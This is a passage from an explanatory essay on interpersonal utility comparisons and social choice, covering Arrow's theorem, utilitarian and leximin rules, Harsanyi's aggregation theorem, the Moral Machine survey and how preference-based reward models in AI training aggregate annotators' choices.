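| 5 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.11 | Garden |
| 7 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | Rehearsal rooms |
| 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 49 | Clinic |

Requiring a common unit does not narrow the choice of Ana's weight here, because the council can give her any weight above zero by choosing the mixture. Any of the three options can therefore win. A town with more varied tastes would have less freedom, because one change would have to serve as the unit for everyone at once.

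Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units may require further economic or moral arguments, and they don't claim that the numbers measure what anyone feels. If utility is measured in pounds, £10 adds 10 to the utility of both a tycoon and a woman who can't pay her rent, though both could rightly say that this doesn't describe their feelings. The theory shows when a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of one thing, but not that this thing is welfare, so Robbins could accept all of it.

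### Nero and the Romans

In 1970 Sen suggested that comparisons might be possible without being exact. Pivato recounts that Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer that without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with a Roman's misery. Sen's *partial comparability* replaces a single set of weights with a range of sets, and ranks one option above another only if it does better under every set in the range.

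Suppose the council is sure that the choice matters at least as much to Ana as to each of the others, and no more than twenty times as much. For every weight on Ana's utility from 1 to 20, the rehearsal rooms come first. At 1 they beat the garden by 2.05 to 2, and at 20 they beat the clinic by 20.1 to 20. The council can't rank the clinic against the garden, because the garden is ahead when the weight is below 2 and the clinic is ahead when it is above 2. But it doesn't need that ranking to choose the rehearsal rooms.

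Without comparisons, the council could rank one option above another only if somebody preferred it and nobody objected, and it couldn't rank any two of these three. With a range of weights from 3 to 20, it could rank all three, with the clinic second. With a range from 1 to 30, it couldn't rank the rehearsal rooms against the clinic, because the clinic wins above 22. Sharper comparisons therefore help only when the range includes a weight at which the ranking changes.

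Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. That seems right when the stakes are so unequal. Rough comparisons are less reassuring when the council has to choose between an ill woman and two neighbours who would like a garden. Someone also still has to defend the upper and lower limits of the range. Robbins's visitor could demand a range that started at ten for members of his caste. The appeal to shared psychology gives the council a reason to refuse him, but it doesn't show whether the upper limit for Ana should be 20 or 30.

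One way to set the limits is to use the spectators' disagreement. Dora gave Ana a weight of 10 and Evan gave her 25. The rehearsal rooms and the clinic both beat the garden at every weight from 10 to 25, so the council can drop the garden even though the spectators disagree about which of the other two should win.

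## Rules that turn comparable utilities into a social ordering

If the council gives up on weights and returns to its original rankings, majority votes on pairs of options again form a cycle. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then runs the winner against the third, the option she saves for last always wins, so she can get any result she likes without changing anyone's vote.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of them produce a *Condorcet cycle* like this one. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that cycles can't happen if the options lie along a line, such as possible budgets for the clinic, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. But a clinic, a garden and some rehearsal rooms don't lie along any obvious line.

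### Arrow's four conditions

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better with rankings alone. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, states the four conditions that Arrow wanted such a rule to meet:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a social ordering whatever rankings people have.
2. *Independence*: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
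3. *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever other people want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails the first because it can produce a cycle, which is not an ordering. The points rule fails the second because moving the garden up or down in Ben's ranking can change the order of the other two options.

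The town's profile helps show why the conditions clash. A group is *decisive* if its preference prevails whenever its members agree. The Pareto condition makes the three residents decisive together, but any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together. Ana ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Chloe ranks them C, A, B.

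1. Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so B ranks above C.
2. If A ranks above C, Ana has prevailed on that pair, although Ben and Chloe both prefer C.
3. If A doesn't rank above C, then C is at least as good as A. Since B ranks above C, it also ranks above A. Ben has then prevailed on that pair, although Ana and Chloe both prefer A.

Either way, one person has prevailed against two. Suppose it was Ana. Independence means that the ranking of A and C can't depend on where anyone puts B, so she prevails on that pair whenever the residents split in the same way. She also prevails on other pairs. Suppose she ranks the options A, C, B, while Ben and Chloe both put C first. A ranks above C because of Ana, and C ranks above B because everyone agrees, so A ranks above B whatever Ben and Chloe think of those two. A few more steps like this show that she is a dictator. The same argument shrinks a decisive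 group of three to two, and repeating it shrinks a group of a million to one person.

### What the rule never hears about

This proof does not use the fact that Ana is ill. Sen (1977) pointed out in *On Weights and Measures* that conditions like Arrow's also restrict information, because they require the ranking to stay the same regardless of certain facts. Roberts credits Sen with the now common view that Arrow's problem comes from asking for a reasonable ordering with too little information about utility.

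Measuring each person's utility on a separate cardinal scale doesn't avoid Arrow's result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain why in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only the utilities of those two, and by changing a scale's unit and zero point we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. Ana's 400 for the clinic and 380 for the rehearsal rooms could equally well be 1 and 0, or 1 and 0.99, so only their order is meaningful.

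Comparing utilities between people helps a society rank its options. The table lists the rules that satisfy the Pareto and independence conditions, treat everybody alike and ensure that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking.

| What the council can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Only each person's own options | None |
| Levels between people | Rank by the utility of whoever holds a fixed position, such as the worst off or the middle person |
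| Gains between people | The sum |
| Levels and gains | The average, adjusted for inequality, which includes the sum and the worst-off rule |

The last row has fewer rules if the council also wants to ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more people, only the sum then remains. If the council allows jumps in the ranking but rules out an extreme preference for inequality, it can also use *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people first and, if they are equally well off, compares the next worst off.

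Even if the council can compare people's levels and gains of utility, it can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In Roberts's two-person example, if utilities of 8 and 14 are as good as 10 each, then 6 and 18 must be too, because doubling every distance from 10 doesn't change anything the council can compare. The council would need an independent, fixed unit for measuring those distances to accept the first spread but not the second.

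To tell whether a plan raises total utility, a council needs to know more than the order of people's gains and losses. Suppose a plan helps Ana by more than it hurts Ben, and hurts Ben by more than it hurts Chloe. If the amounts are 9, 4 and 3, the plan raises the total, but if they are 5, 4 and 3, it lowers it. Roberts proves that if the council knows only the order of the gains and losses between the two options it is ranking, the only remaining rule adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else. Gains involving other options can supply the missing sizes, but the independence condition was supposed to exclude such information.

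A council that knows only how each person ranks the options could still guess at total utility. Roberts notes that the points rule, or Borda rule, amounts to such a guess. Without further information, the expected utility gap between any two neighbouring options in a ranking is the same for everyone, so a utilitarian would naturally count each step as one point.

Arrow's framework also leaves out facts that have nothing to do with utility. Blackorby and Bossert explain that a rule must be welfarist if it handles every profile, satisfies independence and treats two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both. Under such a rule, the last mayor's promise to the musicians couldn't matter in itself. They defend the third requirement with Goodin's point that a change which benefits nobody is an empty gesture. Someone who thinks promises are binding will reply that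 keeping one can be right even if nobody gains.

### Four rules and three plans

Let *u*₁ to *u*ₙ be the utilities of *n* people under some option. Besides leximin, the council could rank options by any of these formulas:

- The *sum* is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.
- A *priority-weighted sum* is *f*(*u*₁) + *f*(*u*₂) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ), where *f* rises ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The square root is one such *f*.
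- The *product*, which is the Nash product mentioned earlier, is (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ), where each *d* is that person's utility under a fixed benchmark, which must be worse for everyone than the options.

Suppose the town has three plans for next year's budget, and the council can compare both levels and gains. The benchmark is 0 for everyone.

| Plan | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Sum | Lowest | Sum of square roots | Product |
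|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 1 | 7.32 | 100 |
| Y | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | **6** | 7.35 | 216 |
| Z | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | 4 | **7.65** | **252** |

Plan X ranks first under the sum, Y under leximin, and Z under both the product and the sum of square roots. Everyone agrees how well off each person would be under each plan, so better measurement would not settle which plan is best.

One family of priority-weighted sums can produce all three results. Blackorby and Bossert describe rules that use *f*(*u*) = −e^(−γ*u*), where a larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. The rule approaches the sum as γ approaches zero, and the worst-off rule as γ grows without limit. Here X wins if γ is below about 0.046, Y wins if it is above about 0.317, and Z wins in between. At the lower boundary, a small gain counts about 1.6 times as much for someone 10 points worse off, and at the upper boundary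 about 24 times as much. The council could reasonably defend many values in that range, and some on either side of it.

These rules need a fixed unit or zero for utility, which comparisons of levels and gains alone don't provide. With γ at 0.1, Z ranks first, but if we multiply everyone's utilities by 10 and keep γ the same, Y does. The square-root rule's ranking stays the same when we multiply all utilities by the same positive number, but it can change when we add the same number to each. If we add 100 to every number in the table, X ranks first, so the rule needs a meaningful zero, such as the point below which a life is not worth living.

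The product rule needs less information about how people's utilities compare. If we multiply all Ana's utilities by 40, every product is 40 times as large and the order stays the same. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule avoids Arrow's result by relaxing independence, so that the ranking of two options can also depend on the benchmark. The choice of benchmark therefore matters. With a benchmark of −20 for everyone instead of 0, X would beat Z by 18,900 to 18,792.

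Hall and colleagues apply the rules to electricity grids that can't accept all the solar power their users generate. If the operator knows how much a lost unit of output harms each user, it can minimise the total harm. If it can tell only who suffers most, it can protect that user. If it can't compare the harm between users at all, it can maximise the product of their utilities, taking a complete shutdown as the benchmark. In the simplest cases, the first rule cuts the least power overall, the second cuts everyone by the same amount, and the third avoids cutting anyone off entirely.

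Checking which rules the available information can support is sensible, but an operator's inability to compare costs doesn't show that the product is fair. Roberts points out that comparisons may be meaningless or merely unavailable. If they are merely unavailable, the operator could try to estimate them and use the rule it thinks right.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem about adding utilities, which came up earlier, gives a reason for choosing the sum that doesn't start from a list of permitted comparisons. Stated in terms of what is good for people, its premises are:

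1. What is better for each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for ranking gambles.
2. What is better overall satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

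Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why a sum follows, using two people who share some fruit. We can use Ana and Ben instead. Give each of them a scale from 0 to 1, and write (0.6, 0.8) for an outcome with utility 0.6 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
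| First toss | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second toss | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first premise makes the two tosses equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben. By the third, they are equally good overall. The second premise says that the overall value of a toss, *V*, is the average of the values of its outcomes. If we set *V*(0, 0) at 0, then

*V*(0.6, 0.8) = *V*(0.6, 0) + *V*(0, 0.8)

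The outcome (0.6, 0) is also as good for both of them as a 60 per cent chance of (1, 0) and a 40 per cent chance of (0, 0). Its overall value is therefore 0.6 times *V*(1, 0), which we can call Ana's weight, *a*. Ben's part works the same way, with a weight *b*, so

*V*(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

The proof assumes that outcomes such as (0.6, 0) are possible, but it has no premise about adding people's welfare. The addition comes from the way expected utility averages over heads and tails.

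The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This lets us measure everyone's well-being on one scale and drop the weights, but it requires comparing levels of well-being between people.

### Twice as big

Sen and John Weymark objected that the numbers in the theorem need not measure welfare, because they come from gambles, like the commuter's 0.8 for the bus. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total well-being is the same whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has 0. But their utilities sum to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so the theorem favours the equal distribution. The rule is then a priority-weighted sum of well-being, and utilitarianism is false.

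Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but argue that the theorem still matters because it shows that the right attitude to risk determines the right attitude to inequality. If it is better for a person to have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing, then the equal world is better too. If the gamble is exactly as good for her, the worlds are equally good. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi would need to show that an even chance of doubling someone's well-being or reducing it to nothing is always as good for her as keeping what she has, which few people find obvious.

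Greaves replies that Sen and Weymark assume well-being already had a definite scale, which the theorem's utilities might or might not match. She compares well-being to the size of a box. If two boxes are cubes, everyone knows what it means for one to be bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, before the 1940s people could say that one life was better than another without having settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. Choices between gambles offer a way to settle this. On her view, Harsanyi made a vague term precise and then showed that overall good, in that sense, is a weighted sum, with the weights still to be fixed.

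This is a good defence of Harsanyi against the charge of confusing two quantities, but it leaves the sum with less content than it seems to have. Ranking gambles cautiously produces utilities that flatten at the top, and adding them favours equality. Greaves could call the resulting social ranking utilitarian, and Sen could call it a priority-weighted sum of something else, but they would rank the town's plans the same way. The council would still have to decide how much caution is right. Rival ways to set the utility scale, such as Edgeworth's just-noticeable increments of pleasure or the health economists' trade-offs of time, may also not match the one derived from gambles.

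### A fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally ill, there is one dose of medicine, and giving it to either of them would be equally good overall. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions then imply that tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance. He accepted the conditions for an individual, who can reasonably care only about outcomes, but he thought a society should also care about how it chooses.

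Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully. If Ben loses without having had a chance, he suffers an unfairness that he doesn't suffer if he loses a toss. "Ana gets the dose" therefore describes two different outcomes, and the theorem no longer implies that they are equally good. This saves the premise, but the profile must now include a number for how bad the unfairness is. It also makes the conditions harder to violate, since almost any objection to them could be turned into another feature of the outcome.

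The third premise, the ex ante Pareto principle, has a problem too. Suppose the council can give Ana and Ben 5 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both expect 5.5 from the toss, so the principle favours it. But the council knows that one of them will end up with nothing. Greaves notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the premise. Its defenders can ask on whose behalf the council would refuse a gamble that Ana and Ben are both right to want.

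### Losses that other people's gains don't repay

Under plan X, Chloe has 3 fewer units of utility than under plan Z, Ana has 1 more and Ben has 3 more, so the town's total is 1 unit higher. One person who gave up 3 units this year to gain 4 next year would come out ahead, but Chloe only loses, because the gains go to Ana and Ben. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends to a whole society reasoning that suits a single person, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons.

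A utilitarian can answer that the sum does treat people as separate, since it starts with a number for each of them. Refusing the trade also imposes a larger loss on Ana and Ben than the gain it gives Chloe. Whenever people disagree, any social ordering favours some of them over others, so the fact that people are separate can't by itself show which trades are wrong. It does undermine the argument that a society should maximise its total simply because a sensible person would maximise their own.

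Rawls wanted society to arrange its inequalities for the benefit of the worst off, though he measured their position by goods such as income and opportunity rather than by utility. He argued that people would choose this principle if they didn't know who they would be. Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment to defend maximizing the sum of utilities, replied that nobody sensible chooses by looking only at the worst outcome. Someone who did, he argued, would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash.

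John Taurek rejected comparing totals. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that the five deaths don't add up to a larger loss, because each person loses only their own life and nobody suffers the combined loss.

There is an argument for saving the larger number that doesn't involve adding up losses:

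1. Saving Ana and Ben is better than saving Ana alone, because it is better for Ben and worse for nobody.
2. Saving Ana alone is as good as saving Chloe alone, if everyone counts alike.
3. So saving Ana and Ben is better than saving Chloe alone.

Leximin also ranks saving two higher. Someone dies either way, so the worst-off person fares equally badly in both outcomes, but the second worst-off person fares better if two are saved. A rule that compared only the worst off would rank the outcomes equally. Taurek could avoid the conclusion that saving two is better by rejecting the second step. He thought outcomes are better or worse only for particular people, not overall. This view is consistent, but it means giving up a social ordering, and a council that did so would have no ranking to defend when it sent an ambulance to one crash rather than another.

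Counting lives is easier to accept than letting many small gains outweigh one large loss. If a death lowers total utility by 1,000,000 and a headache lowers it by 1, the total is higher with one death than with 1,000,001 headaches. Alastair Norcross replied that we already accept such trades, since people drive to the chemist for headache pills at a tiny risk of a fatal crash. If enough people make the trip, somebody will probably die. The ex ante Pareto principle supports him, because each driver has reason to take the risk. Critics can answer that accepting a small risk for yourself is different from being the person a council has chosen to let die, but they must then say at what level of risk the difference begins.

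### The utility monster and its opposite

Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from consuming things than anybody else loses by giving them up. A society that maximised the sum of utilities would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Suppose a town has 100 loaves to share among nine people and a monster. Each loaf adds 1 to a person's utility and 10 to the monster's, however many loaves they already have. Without bread, everyone's utility is 0.

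| Rule | Loaves for the monster | Loaves for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 52.6 | 5.3 |
| Product | 10 | 10 |
| Leximin | 1.1 | 11 |

So the monster is an objection specifically to the sum, and the product and leximin easily avoid the problem. Utilitarians usually reply that no such being exists, because real people get less from a hundredth loaf than from a first. Parfit added that we can't imagine what a life so much better than ours would be like, so our reaction to the story may be a poor guide. That seems right for a monster whose gains outweigh those of millions of people, but we can easily imagine someone who gets ten times as much from a loaf as others do.

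Leximin protects people from losing out to somebody who gains unusually much from resources, but it can also make them much worse off for the sake of somebody who gains almost nothing. Suppose the tenth person is ill and gets only 0.01 units of utility from each loaf. Leximin gives her about 92 of the 100 loaves, leaving everyone with a utility of about 0.9. Equal shares would give the other nine people a utility of 10 each and her 0.1.

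### Ranking only some of the options

A council that can't settle on one rule, or on exact comparisons, can still rank some options. It can use Sen's partial comparability, as it did earlier for the range of weights on Ana. Suppose the council wants the highest total utility, and a unit of Chloe's utility could be worth up to 1.3 times as much as a unit of Ana's or Ben's. X still ranks above Z, and Z above Y. If the limit is 1.5 times, X and Z both still rank above Y, but the council can't rank X against Z. At 1.8 the council can say only that Z ranks above Y, and at 2 or more it can't rank any of the plans.

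The council may instead trust its comparisons and be unsure how much priority to give the worse off. It can then add up the utilities of the worst-off person, the worst-off two and all three. If one plan does at least as well as another on each of these totals, and better on at least one, economists say that it has *generalised Lorenz dominance*. The sum, the product, leximin and every priority-weighted sum then agree that it is at least as good. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, Q, with utilities of 10, 4 and 3:

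| Plan | Worst off | Worst-off two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Y | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Z | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Q | 3 | 7 | 17 |

Y and Z both beat Q in every column, so the council can reject Q. A test that required unanimity could not reject it, because Ana prefers Q to both. But none of X, Y and Z beats another in every column, so comparing columns doesn't let the council choose among them.

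Plans that the council can't rank are not equally good. If they were, any improvement to X would put it ahead of Z, but raising Chloe's utility from 1 to 1.1 leaves the two unranked. A council that treats unranked plans as interchangeable could swap Z for X, and later swap X for a plan with utilities of 8.9, 6.9 and 3.9, which it can't rank against X either. Everyone would then be worse off than under Z. The council can prevent this by refusing any plan that ranks below one it has already given up.

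## How machines are given a society's ranking

A council can reconsider its ranking if it dislikes the result, but a self-driving car whose brakes have failed has about a second to act. Its designers must therefore give it a ranking beforehand, or a way to work one out on the road. The best-known attempt to get such a ranking from the public began as a website.

### The Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose between two possible outcomes of a crash. In one example from Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, three elderly people are crossing a street and two adults and a child are in the car. Other dilemmas involved doctors, criminals, homeless people, dogs and cats. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that the site had collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from millions of people in 233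 countries and territories.

According to MIT News, 491,921 of the respondents gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and the researchers found that moral preferences did not differ markedly by these traits. They found larger differences between countries, which they sorted into three clusters. Sophos' *self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) lists North America and much of Europe in the western cluster, Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan in the eastern, and Latin America and some countries with French influence in the southern. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the eastern cluster and stronger in the southern. A single worldwide ranking would therefore depend partly on how many people from each cluster visited the website.

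In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a system that could decide new dilemmas. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes how a car would use it. The system estimates how much weight each person gives to the features of an option, such as whether a potential victim is a child, and then averages the weights across people. The car multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

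Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a voting rule that never picks an option that another option *swap-dominates*. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that places it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) develops conditions of this kind further, and its intended applications include kidney exchanges and advice to judges as well as cars.

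Averaging people's weights can give a minority less than its share of decisions. Suppose 70 people care only about how many people the car saves, and 30 care only about how young they are. The average weights are 0.7 on numbers and 0.3 on youth. When the groups disagree, the minority wins only if its option's advantage in youth is more than 7/3 times the other option's advantage in numbers. If we plot each dilemma by those two advantages, and every direction on the graph is equally likely, the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. If the two groups' weights pointed 150 degrees apart instead of 90, it would win only about 13 per cent.

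*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions the step from a survey to an automated decision, and how anyone could know whether that decision is moral. Testing the system against more survey answers would show only how well it agrees with the people who answered. It may not even predict individual people's answers well. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) took 200 people from the Moral Machine data, fitted weights to four fifths of each person's choices and predicted the rest. The predictions were right 60 per cent of the time. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, they scored 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 scored by giving every choice even odds. An average over a million people can still be accurate, because many of the errors cancel out, but it doesn't reliably show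 how any one voter would have voted.

### From choices to a score

Developers of chatbots use a related method on a much larger range of questions. A *language model*, the program behind a chatbot, can give many different answers to the same request. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers push it towards the answers that people prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

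1. People called *annotators* see two answers to a request and pick the better one.
2. The developers fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The fit assumes that the chance of somebody preferring *y* to *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts 73 per cent for the higher answer, and a lead of 2 predicts 88 per cent.
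3. The developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

This makes sense if one answer is better and annotators sometimes make mistakes. When 27 per cent of them pick the less accurate summary, they may have read it carelessly. But annotators can also disagree because they want different things. A single score then combines their preferences, so the developers are using an aggregation rule whether or not they meant to.

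Halpern and colleagues find that in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the model ranks answers by *Borda score*. An answer's Borda score is the chance that an annotator prefers it to a rival drawn at random. If all rivals are equally likely to be drawn, this gives the same order as the points the town used for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

The proof is short. If the reward model predicts that an answer will win fewer comparisons than it really does, raising its score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Against the same set of rivals, a higher score always means a higher predicted share. The answer that actually wins more must therefore have the higher score. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.)

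### One more wording

A man asks a chatbot whether to tell his brother that the brother's novel is bad. Answer X advises him to be blunt, and answer Y advises him to be gentle. Of 100 annotators, 55 prefer X to Y. The developers' sample also happens to include answer Z, which is the same as Y except for a clumsy last sentence. The 55 rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Fitted reward | Majorities won |
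|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55% against Y, 55% against Z | 55% | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 45% against X, 100% against Z | 72.5% | 0.53 | 1 |
| Z | 45% against X, 0% against Y | 22.5% | −0.99 | 0 |

Y gets the highest reward, though most annotators prefer X to Y. The fitted scores imply that 63 per cent would choose Y over X, but only 45 per cent did. X would have come first if Z had not been in the sample.

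Training can turn this small lead into a large one. At the optimum, step 3 multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β*r*), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for changing the language model. If the model gave the three answers equally often at first and β is 5, it will eventually give Y about 93 per cent of the time.

Y has some merit as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this rewards blandness. But in this case Y leads because it beats a worse copy of itself, which is a poor reason to prefer it to X, just as painting the clinic blue or green was a poor reason to change Ana's weight.

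Many developers avoid this result without intending to. They treat disagreement between annotators as noise, so they replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method known as *Copeland's rule*, and X ranks first because it wins both of its contests. But a win by 55 to 45 then counts the same as a win by 100 to 0.

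A more direct remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the sample. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that one such scheme stops near-copies from changing the scores much. The scheme requires a measure of how similar two answers are, so somebody still has to decide whether "be gentle" and "be gentle, but tell him soon" are one piece of advice or two.

Real reward models are also less flexible than the ideal one, because they score every answer with the same set of adjustable numbers. They can therefore get even a unanimous preference wrong. As a crude example, suppose a reward model sees only an answer's length, and its score can only rise or fall steadily with length. Every annotator ranks 50 words best, then 11, then 10, with 500 words by far the worst. A score that falls with length is the easiest way to fit these choices, because the gaps between 500 words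 and the rest are so large. The reward model then ranks 10 words above 11 and 11 above 50, the reverse of what every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that similar failures can occur with many features and with some more complex reward models.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 100 people ask for a biscuit recipe. Answer P is short, and answer Q adds a long warning about nuts. Sixty people have no allergies and would each gain 1 unit of utility from getting P rather than Q, because P is quicker to read. The other 40 are allergic to nuts and would each lose 10. Choosing P over Q would change total utility by 60 − 400 = −340, so a council that added up utilities would choose Q.

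The reward model has no information about who has an allergy. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. They showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback combines the preferences of people with different hidden contexts by Borda score. They propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers could then take a wide spread for P as a warning that it suits some people and may be dangerous for others.

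With only two answers, the Borda score is just the share of votes, and that share depends on how consistently people choose:

| How people choose | Share choosing P | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always picks their favourite | 60% | P |
| By the logistic formula in step 2 | 44% | Q |
| By the same formula, with every difference doubled | 53% | P |

In the second row, the 60 people care so little that they pick P only 73 per cent of the time, and the 40 almost never pick it. P gets about 44 votes out of 100 (60 × 0.73) and loses. In the third row, the annotators are more careful, so their choices follow their preferences more closely. The 60 now pick P 88 per cent of the time and it wins, so more careful annotation has produced a worse result even though people's relative stakes are the same.

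So a strong preference counts for more than a weak one only because people with weak preferences sometimes choose against them. Once someone always picks the same answer, caring more about it adds no weight. If the 40 people stood to lose 1,000 each instead of 10, they would choose Q no more often.

The same 44 per cent could come from a very different group. If 40 people gain 10 from P and 60 lose about 2.7, the formula again gives P about 44 per cent of the votes, but P now raises the total by about 240. The developers couldn't tell the two groups apart by collecting more votes of this kind. People also waver for reasons other than not caring, such as tiredness or a badly worded question, so even frequent inconsistency is a poor measure of how much is at stake.

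### How much welfare the choices can hide

We can measure how bad such a mistake is by dividing the welfare of the best option by the welfare of the option chosen. Suppose the 60 people get 0.1 from P and nothing from Q, while the other 40 get 1 from Q and nothing from P. Average welfare is 0.06 with P and 0.4 with Q, so if P is chosen, the ratio is about 6.7. *Distortion* is the largest such ratio across all sets of utilities between 0 and 1 that could have produced the same choices.

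Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion proved by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang. Let η measure how closely choices follow utilities, so that a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(η × the difference in utility). If a model is trained on a reward model with no penalty for changing from its starting point, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that collects one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. These results hold when η is large. As a rough guide, if η is 20, reward-model training could deliver a twentieth of the available welfare or less, and the best method using one comparison per annotator could deliver as little as a tenth.

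*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the η/2. It uses no scores and trains a language model so that its answers do as well as possible against the strongest rival. When majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the clinic, the rehearsal rooms and the garden, the result is a lottery that gives each option a one-third chance. But the method still relies on the votes, so if everyone consistently picks their favourite recipe, it chooses P.

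Asking people for slightly more information can help show how their preferences differ. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but multiplying utilities favours the first. One comparison per annotator can't show whether people are all indifferent or split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons each, and some assumptions about how preferences are structured, researchers can work out what types of people there are and how common each is. How long people take to choose may also indicate something about how much they care.

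### Tracing a system's effects on each person

Annotators are often not the people a system will affect most. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a method for working out how a system's choices affect each person, which assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features.

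Suppose a charity's software sends surplus food to one of two shelters. The first is needier by 3 units, and the second is closer by 1. For each decision, we subtract one half from the probability that the software chooses the first shelter, then multiply the difference in each feature by the result. If the software always chooses the first, that gives 1.5 for need and −0.5 for closeness. The average over all the decisions is the software's *impact*. Multiplying each part of the impact by the weight a person gives that feature, then adding the results, shows how much better off she is than if the software had tossed a coin each time. A volunteer who gives need a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 2 gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A driver who gives need the same weight but closeness a weight of 4 gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so he would have preferred the coin.

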